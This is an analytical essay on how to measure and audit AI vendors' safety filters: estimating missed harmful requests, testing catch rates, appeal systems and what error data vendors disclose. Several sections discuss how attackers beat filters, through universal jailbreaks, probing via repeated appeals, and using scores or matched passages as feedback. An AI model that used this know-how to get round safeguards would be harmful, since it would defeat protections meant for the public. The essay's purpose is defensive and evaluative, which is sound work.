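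Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* used it to estimate how many deaths were missing from two lists. *Hepatitis A surveillance* used Chapman's version for small samples, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one at the end.

The method requires no search through 196,200 passes, but it assumes that the two detectors' successes are independent, which is unlikely here. An openly malicious request is easy for both the filter and the screener to catch, and a well-disguised one is hard for both. The screener probably catches fewer than half of the requests that fooled the filter, so the true number of misses is probably above 200. Public health researchers know this bias well. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the total comes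 out too low when a case that appears in one source is more likely to appear in the other.

The error can be large. For example, suppose two detectors each catch 80% of 400 obvious harmful requests and 10% of 400 disguised ones. Each detector finds 360 requests, and 260 of these are found by both. The formula estimates 498 harmful requests in total, which implies that the filter missed 138, when it actually missed 440. Another 300 requests that neither detector could recognize would not change any of the three counts, so the estimate would stay the same.

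Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents' logs, where a separate ledger gave the true number of actions. In the main experiment, an outage hit both telemetry logs (the software's running records) at the same time. When the estimate relied on those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the state the agents left the system in raised this to 269. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made log entries 20% more likely to be lost for actions that this added record could not show. The share of intervals that contained the true number fell from 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so an analyst would have had no warning.

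Adding more AI models may not solve the problem, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the relationship between pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculated that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which is another reason to avoid a screener from the filter's own vendor. Using a screener with a different design may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

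A better second source responds to what happened rather than to the wording of the request, because a disguise that gets a request past two language models doesn't necessarily hide the damage. For example, a bank's fraud team might trace a scam to a customer's account, or a security firm might find malware and report where it came from. Such reports are rare and slow to arrive, and the deployer has to match each one to a particular request. Without a source like this, the deployer should treat the two-detector figure as a rough minimum.

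### Testing with known harmful requests

Instead of searching for misses, a tester can send the filter requests already known to be harmful. If the filter catches 475 of 500, its catch rate is 95%, with a confidence interval of about 93% to 97%. A perfect score, like a clean sample, doesn't rule out misses. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes safety as "an upper bound, not a zero count". In that study, 20 checks without a failure were still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

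Vendors, the specialist firms they hire and government institutes run most of these tests, because a deployer needs the vendor's permission to send forbidden requests. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June retraining. The outside testers of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent included UK AISI and the research organization FAR.AI, according to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*.

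Some outside safety tests measure the model without its filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biology tests in which OpenAI turned off its biological filters so that the testers could find out what the model could do. The results are useful for deciding how strict the filter should be, but they can't be used to calculate its miss rate.

Test sets have to stay secret. The questions in a good biology set may be dangerous in themselves, and a list of those that got past the filter would help attackers. Secrecy also prevents developers from training a filter on the test set, which would inflate its scores. In face recognition, *Contamination at the Operating Point* reports that overlap between training and test identities inflated accuracy at strict settings by an order of magnitude.

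A test set is hard to keep secret once testing begins, because the vendor receives every request. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and this would presumably include an outside tester's questions. The company says it won't use this data for training, according to The Hacker News, but a tester would be wise to get a specific agreement that covers the filter as well as the model. Test sets can also become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a standard set of forbidden requests that recent models handled almost perfectly, so OpenAI built a harder one. The holder of a secret set should therefore keep some questions unused for later tests.

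As with harmless test sets, the measured catch rate depends on the mix of requests. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested openly available guardrail models, which do the same job as vendors' filters. Their performance varied widely between categories of harm, and they generally missed more harmful content than their precision would suggest. *TRACE* (2026) found that some kinds of disguise made even strong models much less reliable. An overall catch rate can hide a category in which the filter misses most requests, and a test set of plainly worded requests can make a filter look more reliable than it is.

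The deployer can check a published catch rate against its own reviews. If the filter caught 95% of the harmful requests in the deployer's traffic, it would have missed only about 19 while correctly blocking 360. But the reviewers' sample implied about 100 misses among the requests the screener picked alone. Either the harmful requests in the deployer's traffic are harder to recognize than those in the test set, or the vendor and the deployer are applying different standards. Both possibilities are worth raising with the vendor.

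### Ordinary misses and skilled attackers

A fixed test set also can't show how the filter would perform against someone who is trying to beat it. An attacker can try something else after each block and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and 95% in 300. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same request again usually gets the same result, and the vendor may suspend the account, but a skilled attacker also learns from each failure. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests in a test set could therefore provide almost any level of protection against an attacker.

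The Hacker News reports that in an internal launch test of Fable 5 that made no attempt to evade the safeguards, the filters stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. One outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful single-turn requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Yet UK AISI, in a brief initial test, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior. Amazon's researchers found a narrower way around the filter within days of the launch. Anthropic's later figure of over 99% covers only that technique and doesn't predict how well the filter will handle techniques that nobody has reported yet.

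Vendors can therefore tell businesses more about results against skilled attackers by describing the effort each attack took and its consequences than by giving a rate. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. These scores also help show how serious each miss is. A miss rate counts requests for simple malware and for a biological weapon equally, even though misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which is why Anthropic accepted a high number of wrong blocks there.

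Testers who find nothing should report how long they tried, how skilled they were and what access they had. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. This result shows that a universal jailbreak was not easy for those participants to find in June 2026. The rule of three can't be used to conclude that future attackers will find fewer than three per 1,000 hours, because the participants were not a random sample of those attackers.

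## Using appeals to find and estimate wrong blocks

Customers can also report a filter's mistakes by appealing, which means asking the vendor to review a decision. Appeals are good for finding rare problems. If a faulty rule causes 20 of 10,000 blocks, a random sample of 300 blocks will include none of those 20 more than half the time, but a single appeal can bring the rule to the vendor's attention. Appeals are much worse for estimating how many blocks are wrong, because most people never appeal and those who do are not typical.

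### What an appeal record should hold

The deployer's log already identifies the blocked request and the category the vendor gave. For each appeal, the vendor or deployer should add the date, the customer's reason, any evidence, the rule in force when the filter acted, the outcome, and what changed afterwards.

The vendor should also record why it reversed each block, because only some reversals are evidence of a bad classifier. Suppose a security consultancy appeals a blocked penetration test and attaches its client's signed contract. If the vendor then allows the work, the block may still have been the best decision based on the conversation alone. A vendor might also reverse a block because the rules changed or because nobody could find the original request.

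Even a few appeals can signal a problem with a filter. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company monitors how many people appeal each automated tool's decisions and how often they succeed. If the numbers for an AI tool look abnormal, Meta has people label a sample of the tool's recent decisions or, if the tool is clearly broken, retires it. It seems right for AI vendors, too, to monitor appeals first and then label a sample if the numbers look abnormal.

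### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Social media has the most developed system of this kind, largely because of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement covers the restriction, the facts and rule behind it, whether the platform used automated tools, and how to contest the decision.

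The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, obliges the platform to reverse the decision "without undue delay" if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. The platform must also explain its answer and have qualified staff supervise these decisions rather than leave them to software alone.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, this usually costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. The rulings aren't binding, but both sides have to engage in good faith.

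Article 15 requires platforms to publish the number of internal complaints, the grounds for them, the decisions, the median time taken and the number of reversals. The Act has separate rules on reporting the accuracy of automated tools. A common template has applied since July 2025, and platforms published the first reports in that format in February 2026, according to the European Commission.

These rules cover platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they probably don't apply to a business's private requests to an AI model. They still show what a legally required appeal system can produce.

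### What the platforms' figures show

In the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Reversal rates vary widely around this average. The TikTok and YouTube figures below come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and the last row comes from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies.

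| Reviewer | Period | Complaints or disputes | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on removed posts | January–June 2025 | 2.25 million | 35% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

YouTube may get more hopeless complaints, or its reviewers may be more reluctant to reverse a decision, so we can't conclude that TikTok makes nearly five times as many mistakes. Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated removals. Both this figure and the 46.2% could be right, because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, and the complaints may include account bans and other actions that the checks left out.

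The last row leaves out most of the Appeals Centre's decisions. In another 7,378 cases, mainly account suspensions, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default without reviewing the platform's decision. Including those cases would raise the centre's overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

Default rulings probably also explain much of the 85.5% loss rate that Maynard found for platforms in the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes a similar pattern at User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of the article's authors. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied that content, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the user. Platforms lost 84.4% of all the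 cases User Rights concluded, compared with 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review.

A ruling for the user doesn't always change what the platform does with the content. Eder and colleagues report that the final treatment matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms.

### Why the overturn rate is not the false positive rate

Suppose an AI vendor's filter blocks 10,000 requests. Customers appeal 200 of the blocks, and the vendor reverses 120. The overturn rate is 120/200, or 60%.

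Assume for now that the vendor decided every appeal correctly. Then at least 120 blocks were wrong and at least 80 were right, but nobody has looked at the other 9,800. The number of wrong blocks could be anywhere between these limits:

minimum = reversals = 120

maximum = all blocks − upheld appeals = 10,000 − 80 = 9,920.

Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of allowed requests. If the filter judged 2 million requests, and almost all were harmless, the rate is between about 0.006% and 0.5%. The 60% overturn rate is at least 120 times as high because it divides by appeals instead of allowed requests.

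Facebook's figures leave almost as much uncertainty. The platform removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU in the first half of 2025, received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 items. If Meta judged every complaint correctly, and all the complaints concerned removals from the same six months, somewhere between 3.3% and 94% of the removals were wrong. But some complaints concerned earlier removals, and Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

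The breakdown by type of violation shows how little the overturn rate reveals about decisions that nobody contests:

| Reason for removal on Facebook | Removals | Share with a complaint | Share of complaints that led to a restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 13.7% | 55% |
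| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21.4% | 12% |

Meta reversed 94% of the contested cybersecurity removals. One faulty rule could have caused most of the complaints, or the entire category could have been unreliable. It's impossible to tell which from the complaints alone, because nobody contested the other 97% of the removals.

### Reviewing blocks that nobody appealed

The vendor can estimate how many of the unappealed blocks were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. Suppose reviewers label 300 of the 9,800 under the same written standard as the appeals and find 90 wrong, or 30%. That implies about 2,940 wrong blocks among the 9,800, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,460 to 3,470. Adding the 120 reversals gives a total of about 3,060, with an interval of about 2,580 to 3,590.

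| Evidence | Wrong blocks among 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Appeals alone | 120 to 9,920 |
| Applying the 60% overturn rate to every block | 6,000 (not a valid estimate) |
| Appeals plus 300 random reviews | About 3,060 (2,580 to 3,590) |

About 31% of the blocks were wrong, which is roughly half the overturn rate. The false positive rate is about 0.15%. The 300 reviews narrowed the range from 9,800 blocks to about 1,000. As in the earlier examples, the vendor shouldn't combine the appealed and unappealed blocks into one percentage.

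A deployer can estimate what share of its blocks are wrong by appealing a random sample of them, whether or not a customer complained. If it appeals 200 blocks and the vendor reverses 130, the estimate is 65%, with an interval of 58% to 71%. This overturn rate does measure the share of wrong blocks, as the vendor judges them, because the deployer chose the appeals at random. If the deployer's own reviewers found 80% of its blocks wrong, the difference suggests that the vendor and the reviewers are applying different standards or that one of them is making mistakes.

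### Who appeals, and who decides

In the example, customers appealed 120 of about 3,060 wrong blocks (3.9%) and 80 of about 6,940 correct ones (1.2%). Those two percentages can change without any change in the filter. If the vendor added a one-click appeal button, and appeals of correct blocks tripled from 80 to 240 while appeals of wrong blocks stayed at 120, the overturn rate would fall from 60% to 33%.

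Many people don't know that they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling users about dispute bodies, though the law requires them to. Maynard counted only 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. With AI filters, a customer who gets a passable answer from a fallback model may not realize there was a block to appeal.

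The effort of appealing also affects how many wrong blocks are appealed. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. An AI customer usually has easier options than appealing. OpenAI suggests that users whose request is allowed by its policies try again with a narrower version, and it may also offer a faster, less capable model. Someone who gets an answer that way has little reason to appeal, and without an appeal the block isn't counted in the appeal statistics.

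Organized groups can instead raise the share of appeals that succeed. digiQ, a Slovak association that campaigns for online safety, sent the Appeals Centre disputes about hateful posts that platforms had left up, and won 84% of those in which the centre saw the content. An AI vendor could see the same effect if one large deployer started checking its blocks carefully and appealing only the clear mistakes.

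Fear of penalties discourages some honest appeals. The DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. Even if those suspensions were justified, a user who isn't sure of the rules might reasonably decide not to risk an appeal. A security researcher whose AI account already has several flags has even more reason not to appeal.

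Reviewers introduce another bias if they defer to the filter. Suppose they mistakenly uphold a quarter of the wrong blocks they see. The 120 reversals then came from 160 wrong blocks, so 80% of the 200 appealed blocks were wrong. Reviewing more blocks in the same way won't help, because the estimate from the random sample will be too low for the same reason. The estimated total would be 3,060, when the correct total was about 4,080.

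To measure this, the vendor can include appeals where the block was upheld in a blind review by other people. If the new reviewers would reverse many of those blocks, the published overturn rate is too low. The original appeal reviewers may still need to see the customer's explanation, so the vendor should record separately whether they would have reversed the block without it.

### Why appeals reveal so little about misses

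On social media, people can complain about harmful content that a platform failed to remove. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million complaints from people who had reported unpaid content, such as posts, and disagreed with the result. It removed 190,252 items in response. The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 63% of the more than 2,100 cases in which it reviewed content they had left up. Even these complaints reveal only the misses that somebody saw and reported.

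Normally no third party sees an exchange with an AI model, and the victim of a resulting scam or cyberattack probably doesn't know that a model helped. A low number of reports would therefore be very weak evidence that the filter misses few harmful exchanges.

### AI vendors' appeal channels

OpenAI offers several ways to object, depending on what it has done:

| Channel | What it is for | What the customer can expect |
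|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | One response | Feedback for improving the system; account-level checks stay in place |
| Support ticket | Harmless or authorized requests that OpenAI repeatedly blocks | No stated deadline |
| Appeal through support | A wrongly imposed cybersecurity limit on access | Possible restoration before the seven days end |
| Email or support appeal | Enforcement such as an account ban | Reversal if the appeal succeeds |

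Clicking the thumbs-down button takes almost no effort, so it probably collects far more objections than the other channels. But a thumbs-down can also mean that the answer was poor or slow. Without a separate option for "this block was a mistake", the totals would be hard to use as counts of appeals.

A support ticket gives OpenAI much better evidence. OpenAI asks for the request ID, a description of the task, the exact safety message, the product and the customer's workspace or organization. But writing a ticket for each error is impractical for a deployer with hundreds of wrong blocks. The advice to contact support when a request is "repeatedly blocked" may also discourage reports of one-off errors.

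OpenAI also handles appeals against lost access through support. A successful appeal restores access but doesn't show whether the filter was wrong about any particular request, so it belongs in the account statistics.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains how to appeal a ban or other enforcement and warns that misuse of the complaints process "may also result in action". It doesn't give the number of appeals or reversals. OpenAI could publish these numbers without revealing anything about how its filters work. Ideally, it would report wrong blocks, access limits and bans separately.

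OpenAI and Anthropic also let vetted customers apply for looser safeguards. This can prevent future blocks but doesn't correct past ones. It may not help a deployer's customers, because in managed workspaces OpenAI limits its Trusted Access program to approved internal users and work.

### A usable appeal interface for deployers

A deployer mostly needs to send the vendor a list of blocks and get a list of decisions back. The interface could work like this:

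| Part | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Bulk submission | Accept a file of request IDs, with the content attached if the vendor no longer has it |
| Reason code | Let the deployer choose from a short list, such as "harmless as written", "authorized work" or "triggered by a file or tool" |
| Sampling label | Mark whether a customer complained or the deployer picked the block at random |
| Outcome | Return "upheld", "filter error", "allowed on new evidence" or "undecided" for each block |
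| Effect | State whether similar requests from this deployer should now pass |
| Deadline | Give a date for each decision, and count late ones separately |

The effect matters more here than on social media, where a platform can restore a deleted post. A person who needed help with a server yesterday isn't helped by learning today that the block was wrong. The vendor has to fix the cause, perhaps by changing the rule, adding the example to the filter's training data or giving the deployer a limited exception. If it can't do any of these yet, it should still record the error and tell the deployer to expect more like it.

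Meta takes a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints on Facebook and Instagram, while the Appeals Centre takes an average of 65 days. Since OpenAI's access limits usually last seven days, an appeal against one needs an answer within a day or two. A week seems reasonable for deciding appeals against a large batch of individual blocks. The deployer also has to file quickly, because its protected copy may be the only one left after Anthropic's 30-day retention period ends.

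If the vendor misses the deadline, the appeal shouldn't succeed automatically. The Appeals Centre's default rulings put pressure on platforms to cooperate, but with a biology filter the same rule would let attackers submit thousands of appeals and wait for the vendor to miss some of the deadlines. Publishing the number of late decisions would put some pressure on the vendor without unblocking anything.

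### Stopping attackers from testing the filter

An attacker could send 500 versions of a forbidden request, appeal every block and look for versions that reviewers consider harmless. The attacker can already learn from the blocks what the filter stops. The appeals would also reveal which versions human reviewers judged closest to acceptable, and a successful appeal might open a permanent gap in the filter.

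The vendor can make this much less useful to an attacker. It should accept appeals only from verified organizations, and only for requests they actually sent, so that nobody can ask about hypothetical wording. It can group near-identical requests and give one decision for the group, so the attacker would get one answer instead of 500. The reply should leave out the filter's score and the words that triggered it. Any exception should apply only to the deployer that appealed and to that type of work, and the vendor should be able to withdraw it.

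Limits on the number of appeals should grow with the deployer's traffic. A flat limit of 50 a month might be enough for a small business but would prevent a large one from appealing a useful random sample. The vendor can also return decisions in weekly batches, which slows down anyone who wants to adjust their wording after each decision. Honest deployers would have to wait too, so urgent appeals against lost access should get a faster queue.

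Losing an appeal shouldn't by itself count against an account. The vendor upheld 70 of the 200 blocks in the random sample, so penalizing unsuccessful appeals would punish the deployer for measuring the filter properly. The vendor should instead look for signs of probing, such as one customer gradually rewording the same forbidden request. It can use the end-user identifiers to restrict that customer while the deployer's other appeals continue.

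## Judging what each disclosed detail is worth to an attacker

Leaving the score out of appeal replies would achieve little if the vendor already attached it to every block. A vendor can test a proposed field by asking what an attacker would learn from it beyond the fact that the filter blocked the request. The attacker wrote the request, can read the published rules, and can see how long the answer took and which model wrote it. A field that only repeats this information gives the attacker nothing new, even if it looks sensitive.

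The added-information test resembles an older idea in computer security. Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) tries to reconcile two slogans, the cryptographers' "no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships". One variable in the model, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). The test estimates how much disclosing one extra field would raise L.

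### How much a field can reveal

A field with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits of information per request. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

| Field | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or not | 2 | 1 bit |
| Anthropic's category for a block (five names or null) | 6 | About 2.6 bits |
| Score in hundredths, from 0.00 to 1.00 | 101 | About 6.7 bits |

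A field reaches these upper limits only when every value is equally likely. The average information is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the values, where p is each value's probability. Someone who asks for malware can already guess that the category will be `cyber`. If that guess is right 98% of the time, and the other five values share the remaining 2% equally, the category provides only about 0.19 bits on average.

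The number of bits in a disclosed detail doesn't measure how much it helps an attacker either. A random request ID can carry more than 100 bits and reveal nothing about the filter. Identifying which of 20 sentences triggered a block takes at most 4.3 bits, fewer than the filter's numerical score, but probably helps an attacker more because it shows what to change.

Withholding scores slows attackers down but still lets them gather information, because seven block-or-pass decisions can together carry slightly more information than one score. Repeated feedback of any kind can help people evade a filter. The US standards agency NIST (2025) accordingly classifies attackers' access to AI models partly by how detailed the output of each query is.

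### Applying the test to each field

| Field | What it adds to the visible block | Likely value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The block itself | Nothing, since this is the starting point | Already available |
| Category | Usually confirms the topic of the request | Low |
| Stage | Whether the filter acted before or during the answer | Low |
| Filter version | When the filter changed | Low |
| Score | How close the request came to passing | High |
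| Threshold | Where the boundary lies on the filter's scale | Low alone, high with scores |
| Matched passage | Which words caused the block | High |
| Written explanation | Depends on how specific it is | Low if generic, high if specific |

Disclosing the category of a block is easy to justify because it helps honest deployers count blocks and fix their own prompts. Hiding the category might not work anyway. Anthropic charges for early blocks in three of its five categories, so a customer could learn something about the category from the bill.

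Reporting the stage at which a filter acted tells an attacker almost nothing new. Anyone who streams an answer can already see whether it stopped partway through, and without streaming, they can usually tell from the token counts.

Attackers could learn from a new version label that a technique that failed last week might be worth another try. But they could find that out with a single request, whereas a deployer currently has to run a test set every day to notice the same change, so the label seems well worth publishing. Release notes need more care, because a detailed description of what the new version catches would also reveal what the old one missed. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's filter in June, it announced the change and the 99% block rate without explaining the technique.

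Scores are different because they distinguish between requests that get the same decision. When two requests are blocked today, an attacker can't tell which came closer to passing, but scores of 0.71 and 0.99 would show this. Reporting three broad bands instead of hundredths would reduce the most each score can reveal from 6.7 bits to 1.6, and reviewers could still use the bands to look for misses.

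The threshold is useless to someone who can't see any scores, because a value like 0.7 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. But if a vendor published scores and kept the threshold secret, customers could work out the threshold by comparing the scores of blocked and passed requests. Vendors therefore have to assess combinations of fields as well as single ones.

The matched passage is the hardest detail to decide on, because disclosing it would also help honest deployers most. When a coding agent reads 40 files and the filter blocks the next request, the developer may not know which file triggered it. Instead of the passage, a vendor could report whether the trigger was in the user's message, the system prompt, a file or a tool result. This would reveal at most two bits of information and help the developer know where to look without identifying the words.

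Written explanations range from harmless to very revealing. The example in Anthropic's documentation, that the request "could enable cyber harm", only repeats the category. An explanation written for the particular request could reveal as much as a matched passage.

### The case for secrecy

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) set out a formal case for secrecy in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*. They define the price of transparency as the designer's cost when users know the algorithm and can adapt to it, divided by the designer's cost when the algorithm is secret. If secrecy stops people from adapting, publishing the algorithm can only help them game it.

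In practice, people try to work out secret rules. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system, whose secret algorithm volunteers tried to reconstruct from data that members of the public had donated. The researchers define an opposite quantity, the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when users guess the rule − error rate when users know the rule.

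If a bank misjudged 10% of loan applicants who knew its rule and 14% of those who had to guess, the price of opacity would be the difference, four percentage points. Even a slightly wrong guess can cause many errors, because applicants tend to change their applications just enough to pass. They bunch together near where they think the boundary is, so many can end up on the wrong side, including some who would have repaid the loan. In the researchers' experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had less information to guess from. The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces the bank's errors.

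Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar result in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* for people who know only past rules, such as students who look up last year's admission cutoffs. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes. But they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly even after people had adapted to it, which is a strong assumption for a filter that has to stop determined attackers.

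Whether these results apply to AI filters depends on who is sending the requests. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) studies decision-makers who choose their rules partly at random. They do better when they reveal those choices to strategic users, whose interests partly match their own, and when they hide them from pure adversaries. AI filters face both groups. A security engineer who rewords a question about log files wants the same outcome as the vendor, which intends to allow log analysis, but someone seeking ransomware wants a different outcome. The theory therefore supports telling users clearly what the filter should allow, but it doesn't show that a vendor would make fewer mistakes by publishing scores.

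Secrecy can still delay attackers. Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and hopes that it and its partners will find the major ones first. A few extra weeks could help them find and fix a weakness. But secrecy protects less as attackers send more requests, and a vendor that sells access to the public can't hide the filter's decisions from its customers.

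### Publishing rules without publishing scores

A vendor can publish rules describing what a filter should stop without publishing the scores the filter gives to particular wordings. Anthropic did this with its four-category list for Fable 5. Attackers didn't need the list to learn that Anthropic wants to block ransomware. A few entries are less obvious, such as the one that puts captcha solving outside the cybersecurity filter's scope, but an attacker could probably have learned that from one request. The list lets honest deployers tell a mistaken block from a deliberate one.

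Search engines have a similar problem with spam sites that try to climb the rankings. EU rules require search engines to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, but not their algorithms. According to Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings*, they can also withhold information that would, "with reasonable certainty", let people manipulate results in ways that deceive or harm consumers. AI vendors could sensibly adopt the same standard. A vendor could then easily justify withholding the words that triggered a biology block, but would struggle to justify withholding the number of appeals it received.

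Payment companies let customers learn the reason for some declined payments but not others. When Stripe declines a card because it suspects fraud, it gives the merchant the code `fraudulent` and tells the merchant to show the customer only a generic decline. It gives similar instructions for lost and stolen cards. But if the customer has mistyped the card's security code, the merchant can ask for the correct one. That detail could help a thief who is guessing the code, but hiding it would leave honest customers unable to correct a typing error. Anthropic's `reasoning_extraction` category is comparable to the mistyped security code, because a developer can often fix the problem by removing one instruction from a prompt.

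### The argument for hiding the block

The most secretive option is to hide the block itself by giving the user a deliberately weakened answer that looks normal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits of this kind on requests about developing frontier models. It argued mainly that hidden safeguards can be narrower than visible ones and make fewer mistakes. Goldman reported that when Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives, which at least partly bore out this argument.

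Hiding the block also makes each attempt much less informative to an attacker. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) criticizes the policy but concedes that an attacker would find it much harder to learn from an answer that is only slightly worse than usual. In the earlier example, hidden limits lowered a model's success rate from 60% to 50%. If the limits are equally likely to be on or off, the success or failure of one task gives only about 0.007 bits of information about whether the limits are on. A visible block can give a full bit, about 137 times as much.

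Honest users lose the same information. The article points out that they can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the vendor loses evidence of those mistakes and much of the pressure to correct them. The vendor could also widen the filter without outsiders being sure it had. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that a user can find another way to do the work after seeing a wrong block, but can't detect a silent one.

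A reader commented under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* that Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The work was still good, so they wouldn't have known without the notice. That reader may have lost little, but a researcher comparing two training methods could draw the wrong conclusion if a hidden limit had weakened the code for one of them.

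A low average rate can still mean a high rate for the customers affected. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would have weakened at least 30% of the answers they received.

How well hiding works against skilled attackers is less clear. One commenter argued that China would need only a few hours to learn to recognize the weakened answers. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model at full strength. That objection is reasonable, given how little each answer reveals, but a well-funded group can run many more comparisons than an ordinary deployer. The Codex user in the *Ask HN* post noticed an unannounced switch, but only because the other model's name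 appeared in the log. A hidden limit on the same model would not show up that way.

Another question in the article is why Anthropic didn't use hiding against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater, if it works so well. One good reason is that a weakened security check can be worse than none. A company that doesn't know its review was weakened may release software with a serious hole in it, but if it had seen a block, it would know that it still had to check its code. Hiding the weakening denies attackers feedback, but that doesn't seem to justify the risk when the vendor can slow attackers and still leave each block visible.

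### Limiting how many questions an attacker can ask

Vendors can make feedback harder to get by limiting requests, linking accounts, penalizing repeated violations or charging for blocks. These measures also make honest audits harder, because an auditor has to send many forbidden requests. To estimate a catch rate of about 95% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs roughly 1,825 forbidden requests, of which the filter would block about 1,734.

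Blocked requests count towards Anthropic's ordinary rate limits, but a limit high enough for a busy product would barely slow a test of this size. A separate limit on blocked requests would slow it more. At 100 blocks per account per day, the test would take 18 days, and the vendor might change the filter in the meantime. An attacker with many accounts would finish sooner, so vendors also try to link accounts that belong to the same person.

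When OpenAI blocks a user, it asks the deployer to prevent that user from opening new accounts. This makes it harder for the user to start again, but an auditor may have a good reason to use several accounts, such as checking whether the filter treats new and established customers alike. That can look like an attempt to avoid detection. OpenAI also cannot unblock an individual identifier, so an employee who runs a test under their usual identifier could lose access for their normal work.

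Attackers learn less from penalties that arrive later and depend on a pattern of requests. OpenAI acts when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes thresholds that its guide doesn't state. A customer who loses access may not be able to tell which requests caused it. Unlike a hidden response, the penalty is at least visible once it takes effect, and OpenAI accepts appeals, but an honest deployer still doesn't know what to change.

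These penalties can also ruin a test's results. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's Codex requests to a weaker model. Suppose an auditor shuffles 1,000 harmless requests with 1,000 forbidden ones, and the rerouting begins halfway through. About 500 harmless requests would then look wrongly blocked, giving a false positive rate of about 50% even if the filter had made no mistakes. An auditor therefore has to discard all results from after an account-level penalty begins. Waiting for the penalty to end before resuming the test may not be enough, because OpenAI warned in June that new risky-looking activity could extend its account-level checks.

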